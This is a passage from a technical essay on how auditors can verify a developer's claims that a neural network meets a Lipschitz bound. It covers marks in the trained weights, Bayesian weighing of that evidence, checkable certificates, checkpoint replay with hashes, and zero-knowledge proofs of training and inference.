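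Another possible sign of constrained training is a measured lower bound M very close to the declared bound L, which suggests that the bound constrained the optimiser. In the square-wave experiment, M was 99.9% of the built-in bound for sandwich layers when the bound was 1, and 94.0% when it was 10. For orthogonal layers, the figures were 74.1% and 64.5%. But fitting a square wave favours the steepest slope the network can produce, unlike other tasks. When Kuang and colleagues used sandwich layers in autoencoders that compress MNIST images to eight numbers, M was only 11% of the bound. A developer can also create a close match by training without a constraint, computing a tight upper bound afterwards and declaring that number as L.

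Even a clear mark is weak evidence of when the developer applied the constraint. Each pattern in the table results from a single operation, so it looks the same whether the developer performed that operation at every step or once at the end.

### Accuracy with a small bound

Projecting the weights to meet the bound only at the end of training might make the network less accurate, whereas constrained training lets all the weights adjust to the bound. An accurate network with a small Lipschitz bound could therefore seem to be evidence that it was constrained throughout training.

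The two equally accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers that Newhouse and colleagues tested under attack show how weak this evidence can be. The network with a cap of 3 has a product bound of 15.2, while the one with no cap has a bound of 7,618.8. But they trained the capped network with Muon and the other with AdamW and a different learning rate, so the cap may not account for the whole difference between the bounds.

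These classifiers have no biases, so dividing each of the uncapped network's three matrices by about 7.94 lowers its product bound to 15.2 without changing any decision. The auditor would then have two equally accurate networks with the same product bound, one trained with the cap and the other trained without it and then rescaled.

Scaling the network down shrinks its margins along with its Lipschitz bound, so it would be no more robust than before, and the network trained under the bound would keep its advantage under attack. The ratio of margin to bound is therefore better evidence of training under the bound than accuracy is, because uniform scaling cannot improve it. But the ratio is still a property of the final function, and a developer might achieve a high ratio by other means, such as a penalty that lets the network exceed the bound during training.

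Unlike uniform scaling, clipping only the large singular values can change which class a network predicts. Suppose the last layer computes two class scores by multiplying one feature by 4 and another by 1. An input with feature values 1 and 3 gets scores of 4 and 3, so the network predicts the first class. Clipping the singular values at 1 changes the scores to 1 and 3, and the network then predicts the second class.

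How much accuracy a network loses when it is clipped depends on the network and the cap. An auditor with suitable data could estimate the loss by training reference networks without a cap and measuring their accuracy before and after clipping. If the reference networks lost 20 percentage points and the developer's network was as accurate as an uncapped one, the developer probably did not just clip it once after ordinary training. The developer could still have trained without the cap for nine tenths of the steps, clipped the network, and then recovered the accuracy by training under the cap for the remaining steps.

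With enough reference networks, the auditor could also train a classifier to recognise the marks of a constraint. Its error rate would apply only to networks from runs similar to the reference runs. It might not apply if the developer used an unusual optimiser or tried to imitate the marks.

### How much the marks are worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the marks. Let the odds be the probability that the constraint was in force throughout training, divided by the probability that it was not. After the auditor observes the marks,

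new odds = old odds × P(marks | constrained) / P(marks | unconstrained).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every constrained run leaves the marks and that one unconstrained run in 1,000 leaves them by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and an auditor who began with even odds would be 99.9% confident in the history claim.

This calculation assumes that nobody imposes the constraint after training. Suppose instead that one unconstrained developer in ten clips the finished weights, and that clipping always produces the marks. The probability of seeing them after an unconstrained run becomes

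0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

so the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 10. Starting from even odds, the auditor's confidence is now 91%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of developers who clip.

| Unconstrained developers who clip afterwards | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.9 | 90.8% |
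| 1 in 2 | 2.0 | 66.6% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

A mark that is even rarer in ordinary training hardly helps. If one developer in ten clipped and only one ordinary run in a million had the mark, the likelihood ratio would rise from 9.9 to 10.0. As long as clipping always produces the mark, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of developers who clip.

A mark is more useful if clipping often fails to reproduce it. If only one clipped network in five also had the accuracy and margins of a constrained one, the probability of finding all the marks together after an unconstrained run would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209, and the likelihood ratio would be about 48.

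The auditor needs to estimate how common clipping is among developers who declare a bound, which is hard. Clipping is probably more common among them than among developers in general, because it is an easy way to make a declared claim about the weights true. It may become even more common once developers know which marks auditors look for.

The calculation also has to include developers who switched the constraint on late. Their networks can have the right singular values, high accuracy and good margins because the last part of training was constrained. If such a run produces the same evidence as one constrained from the first step, the likelihood ratio between the two histories is 1, and the audit does not change the auditor's odds between them.

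## What the developer can add to the weights

An auditor who has only the weights may be unable to confirm a true function claim, and can never confirm a history claim. A short certificate, which the developer can compute at any time after training, may be enough to prove the function claim. The developer has to record evidence for the history claim during training.

### Certificates that are easy to check

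Finding a proof of a Lipschitz bound usually takes far more work than checking it. For a given L and non-negative multipliers, the LipSDP condition requires that one matrix have no positive eigenvalue (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*). The developer can therefore run the solver once to find the multipliers and send them with the weights.

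For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, the certificate consists of 3,000 numbers and the matrix has 3,784 rows. A standard routine can test the signs of the matrix's eigenvalues in about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, which takes a fiftieth of a second at 10¹² operations per second. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 735 seconds to find the multipliers for a network with 3,000 hidden neurons. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the computation needed to find or check the multipliers grows with the cube of the number of neurons, but the solver has to repeat this kind of work many times and the auditor does it once.

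The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's solver, because wrong multipliers make the test fail and leave the claim undecided. But the theorem assumes each activation's slope limits are correct, so the auditor has to verify them separately. Suppose a developer declares a bound of 1 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and lists the second neuron's slope as always 0. The matrix passes the test, but the function's slope is 2 for inputs above 1, where both neurons are active.

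A rescaling of the neurons is an even simpler certificate. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best 200 factors, one per hidden neuron, for their unconstrained MNIST classifier, which had a product bound of 26.8. After 31 seconds, the search had lowered the bound to 21.94. ECLipsE, which solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, gave 17.88 but took almost five minutes. If the developer declares a bound of 22 and supplies the 200 factors, the auditor only has to rescale the matrices and compute three spectral norms. A declared bound of 18 would need a certificate based on multipliers.

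When the bound depends on the biases, the certificate can be a list of regions for the auditor to check one by one. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1), the single split at −0.5 described earlier is enough. For a large network, the list could contain billions of regions, and some true claims probably have no short certificate of any kind.

### Networks trained to be easy to check

A developer who expects an audit can penalise the product bound during training to keep it close to the true Lipschitz constant. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues added 0.01 times the product bound to the training loss of an MNIST classifier, which reached 98.6% accuracy on test images. The classifier's Lipschitz constant is between 5.5 and 6 according to the introduction, but between 5.18 and 5.69 according to the averages in the results.

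They also tried other penalties on the same task:

| Penalty | Product bound | Measured lower bound | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.2 | 98.3% |
| Frobenius norms of the matrices | 36.0 | 18.1 | 2.0 | 98.4% |
| Spectral norms, added together | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 98.5% |
| Product bound | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 98.6% |

With the Frobenius penalty, an auditor relying on the product bound could not confirm or reject a declared bound between about 18 and 36. With the product penalty, the undecided range is only 5.2 to 5.7, and the network is no less accurate. The smaller bound also certifies more robustness. It guarantees that at most 7.7% of test images are misclassified under changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25 in the normalised images, while an attack succeeded on 2.6%. Without a penalty, the product bound guaranteed nothing at that distance.

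The penalty works because many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function. Suppose one linear layer multiplies a pair of numbers by (2, 1/2) and the next multiplies the result by (1/2, 2). The pair comes out unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but each layer has norm 2 and the product bound is 4. Training can move both layers to (1, 1) without changing the function, which lowers the product bound to 1. Kuang and colleagues think this explains an earlier result in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), where a product bound also became tight when training favored a smaller bound.

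Their networks replace ReLU with a pair of activations, cosine and sine, which removes dead units and biases, two causes of loose bounds. The slopes of cos x and sin x are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add up to 1, so a unit can never go dead. Biases are unnecessary because sin(x + b) equals sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but its product bound is 2 when it is written as two sine neurons with biases 0 and π. The same function has a weight of 0 on both cosine and sine when it is written with the pair, so its product bound is 0.

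This choice of activation isn't essential. The bound was just as tight for ReLU networks trained with the product penalty, which had an average product bound of 6.37 and a measured lower bound of 5.88. The choice of norm matters more. When Kuang and colleagues used the maximum norm instead of the Euclidean one, the penalised bound was still 3.3 times the measured value.

The later version of the paper studies learning under a constraint, not verification, and compares methods by the loss they reach for a given bound. Both versions test small networks on MNIST, so they don't show that a large model can be this easy to check. A faster training method from ul Abdeen and colleagues, with reported results up to ImageNet, enforces its matrix inequalities only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix can satisfy an inequality on a subspace and violate it elsewhere, so an auditor of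 such a network should test the full matrix.

### Checkpoints and replay

The developer can support the history claim by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training. A list of checkpoints with small norms proves little by itself, because the developer could invent it. If the first and last checkpoints meet a cap on each matrix's norm, so does every point on the straight line between them, and a dishonest developer could present points on that line as a training history. The auditor would expose this by replaying the declared training steps from one checkpoint and checking whether they lead to the next.

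*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a replay scheme for clients who pay a company to train a model and want to check its work. At regular checkpoints, the company computes a hash of the weights, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if any weight changes. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two below it, so the single hash at the top commits the company to every checkpoint. If a client complains, an auditor repeats the whole run and builds a second tree.

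If the two top hashes match, the company trained the model as declared. If they differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find two consecutive checkpoints where they agree on the first but not the second. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge with little computing power can then settle the dispute by rerunning only the training between those two checkpoints.

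The scheme requires both sides to get exactly the same weights, but ordinary training gives different weights on different hardware. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Different types of GPU add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over a training run.

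Srivastava and colleagues have the company and the auditor both compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round the result to 32 bits. This removes nearly all the discrepancies. The rest occur when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the company's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, for instance, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The company therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the direction. The log has to leave out results far from a boundary. For example, if the company rounded 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor got 1.9999, copying "down" would give 1 instead of 2.

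With this method, the weights matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU for both ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the largest overhead. The log for ResNet-50 takes up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes for the whole run of 78,000 steps.

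Srivastava and colleagues don't check any norms, and their auditor replays everything. A cheaper audit of a Lipschitz constraint could replay a sample and measure the norms as it goes. For a run of 100,000 steps, it might work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the code, settings and data, and the auditor chooses the random seed for the initial weights.
2. Every 100 steps, the developer saves the weights and the optimiser's internal state and immediately publishes their hash.
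3. After training, the auditor confirms that the last hash matches the released network and computes every matrix's norm at all 1,000 checkpoints.
4. The auditor picks segments at random, replays each from its saved starting point, measures the norms after every step and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

If the auditor chooses the seed, the developer can't start with the finished weights of an unconstrained run. If the training code projects the weights after each update, the auditor measures the norms after the projection, because the claim is about the projected weights.

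Measuring norms at every checkpoint takes little computation. For LLaMA-2-7B, one checkpoint takes about 10¹⁴ operations, so 1,000 checkpoints take 10¹⁷, around a millionth of the computation used for training. Storing them takes roughly 13 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, plus the optimiser's state. If the checkpoints are genuine, these measurements detect any violation that is still present when the developer saves the weights. Replay is needed only for violations that begin and end between consecutive checkpoints.

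Suppose the constraint failed at some point in 5% of the segments. One random replay misses these with probability 0.95, so 60 replays find at least one with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

For this run, 60 segments are only 6% of the training steps. But if the constraint failed in one of the 1,000 segments, replaying 60 would give the auditor a 6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require replaying 950. A brief violation is likely to go undetected. That may not matter for a claim about most of training, but a single step can be enough to break a privacy guarantee.

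A developer could also falsify the record by taking most of it from a genuine constrained run and adding a single false segment that jumps to weights from a different run. Sampling is likely to miss that segment, but the auditor can catch the jump by measuring the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. With Muon at λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a matrix under the cap of 10 can move by at most 0.04 per step, so a change of more than 4 in a 100-step segment can't be genuine. Researchers have defeated several earlier proof-of-learning schemes, which also relied on saved checkpoints.

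Even a full replay works only if the developer published the hashes during training and at least one honest auditor has access to the data. The developer can instead train inside protected hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. This slows training, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from a single GPU.

### Proofs that keep the data private

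A developer who refuses to show an auditor the training data and every checkpoint can instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on committed data gave a stated result without revealing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) applies this idea to training. The developer generally still has to disclose the training procedure, because it is part of what the verifier checks.

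For the history claim, the developer would have to prove that the run began at the committed weights, followed the declared update at every step, kept every norm under its cap and ended at the released weights. The norm check could itself use a certificate. A matrix W has spectral norm at most c exactly when some matrix R satisfies

RᵀR = c²I − WᵀW.

The developer can find R outside the proof, so the proof only has to show that R satisfies the equation. For a single weight of 0.6 and a cap of 1, R is 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1².

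No proof of this kind appears to have been published for a Lipschitz constraint, but proofs exist for similar constraints. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes earlier work that lets a developer prove that training was differentially private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof of fine-tuning, which fails if the developer skips or reorders updates or changes settings such as the learning rate. The auditor sees only hashes, budgets and whether the run followed the declared policy. A proof like this could also cover a projection that enforces the Lipschitz bound after each update.

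Proving that the declared code ran doesn't prove that the code enforces the constraint. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) tested the official implementation of Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method, by training 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on a neighbouring dataset. An attack could tell the two groups apart more reliably than the claimed privacy guarantee allows. The guarantee would have been false even with a valid proof that the code had run correctly. Likewise, code for spectral normalisation can run exactly as written and still compute the norm of the wrong matrix for a convolution. The proof should therefore cover the norms of the weights.

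The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove training. A training run has many steps, each depending on the last, and often uses random numbers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls training orders of magnitude more complex to prove than inference (running a finished model). The table compares three proof systems with replay. Kaizen is designed to combine proofs across many steps, and VeriLoRA covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to an existing model.

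| Method | Training covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023), proof | One pass of logistic regression over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024), proof | One step on 16 images, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026), proof | One LoRA step, 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| Replay by Srivastava and colleagues | One step on 16 images, VGG-11 image classifier | 6 seconds |

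At Kaizen's speed, proving a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 48 days. Most proof-of-training systems also convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, so they don't prove the floating-point computation that the GPUs performed.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way around both problems. The developer trains the network on GPUs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Separate devices record the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't publish hashes for computations that never happened. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on the GPUs, and the proof checks a random sample of the results against the hashes.

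Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), mainly because GPUs run more slowly when their results must be identical every time. Nobody has measured this on a working system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They consider a proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, the riskiest of these, and say that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million parameters or more. Kaizen appears to have done so for ten million, though in fixed-point arithmetic. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

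The developer could also commit to limits before training, such as a maximum amount of computation, which the proof for each step would then enforce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't mention norm caps, but the largest norm reached so far could be tracked in the same way. Their random sampling would not be enough for this. Checking 4,605 entries of a result will almost certainly find an error that affects at least 1% of the entries, but it has less than a 0.03% chance of finding a single wrong entry in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. One weight of 50 gives a matrix a norm of at least 50, so the proof has to check the norm of the whole matrix.

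### Whether users get the audited weights

Certificates, replays and proofs of training each apply to one set of weights, and the developer might deploy another. If the auditor can inspect the device that runs the model, comparing hashes shows whether the deployed weights are the ones that were checked. The auditor also needs to check that the device uses the declared preprocessing.

If users reach the model over the internet, the auditor can send it inputs and compare its outputs with those of the audited network. If the outputs differ by more than rounding could explain, something has changed. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because a substitute could agree with the audited network on every tested input and differ elsewhere.

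A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show that the committed weights produced a particular answer. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow to prove every answer, but the auditor could request proofs for a few, chosen after the model has responded. The proof system uses fixed-point arithmetic, so it proves the output of a rounded version of the network, and the Lipschitz certificate would also have to account for that rounding.
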